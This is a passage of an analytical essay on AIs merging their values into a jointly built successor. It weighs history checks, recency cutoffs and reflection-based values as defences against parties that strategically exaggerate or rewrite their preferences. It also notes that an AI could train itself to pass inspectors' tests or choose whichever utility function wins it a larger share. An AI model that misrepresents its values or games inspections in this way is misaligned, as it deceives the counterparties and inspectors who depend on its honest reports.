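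Checking a party's history as well as its current code could reveal when its preferences changed. If an AI's utility is now linear but it once chose 5 guaranteed units over a coin flip for 16, its preferences have probably changed. This check requires complete records that are hard to forge, and inspectors who can tell strategic changes from ordinary learning. The party must also be willing to open its files, which may contain military secrets that would help the other side in a war. The parties could build the successor under joint supervision, but this would only let them verify what goes into it, not whether each party has always had the values it contributes.

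Some exaggerated preferences have nothing suspicious in their history, because nobody decided to exaggerate them. People tend to demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005), in *Learning to like what you have*, argue that evolution favours this tendency because it improves a person's position when bargaining over a trade. Similarly, a developer who kept whichever AI models won the best deals could end up with models that had exaggerated preferences, without anyone planning it.

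A simpler policy is to ignore all recent changes, whatever the reason. Inspectors then don't have to judge motives, but they still have to detect changes and agree on what counts as recent. A party that plans far enough ahead can change its preferences before the cutoff. The policy would at least stop penalising the party that had rewritten itself to care about its partner, since that party's goals would again have a weight of 50%.

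The parties might instead use the values that each would hold after careful reflection, with any strategic changes undone. They would all have to accept a method for working out those values. But different methods could favour different parties, so they might end up bargaining over the method.

### Whether there is a utility function to inspect

All these defences assume that a party has a utility function that others can find. A trained AI may have no such function written in its code. Its preferences may be spread across billions of parameters, vary with the situation, or violate the axioms that a utility function requires. Merging such systems' utility functions may be no more realistic than merging those of two people.

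This may change as AI systems improve themselves. An AI with an explicit, stable statement of its values would be harder to manipulate, less likely to drift from its goals, and easier for others to make deals with. Two AIs without such statements could still negotiate over the values of a successor and build it together. Stating values explicitly and building a shared successor might both be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips.

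Until then, inspectors would have to infer an AI's preferences from its behaviour and internal structure, and an AI could train itself to do well on whatever tests they used. Even an honest AI might have to write down a utility function for the first time to merge. If its past choices fit √x and x to the power 0.9 equally well, neither function would be false. But against a partner with linear utility, the Nash rule would give it 33% of the stock if it chose √x and 47% if it chose x to the power 0.9, and inspectors could not prove from its code or history that it had picked the wrong one.
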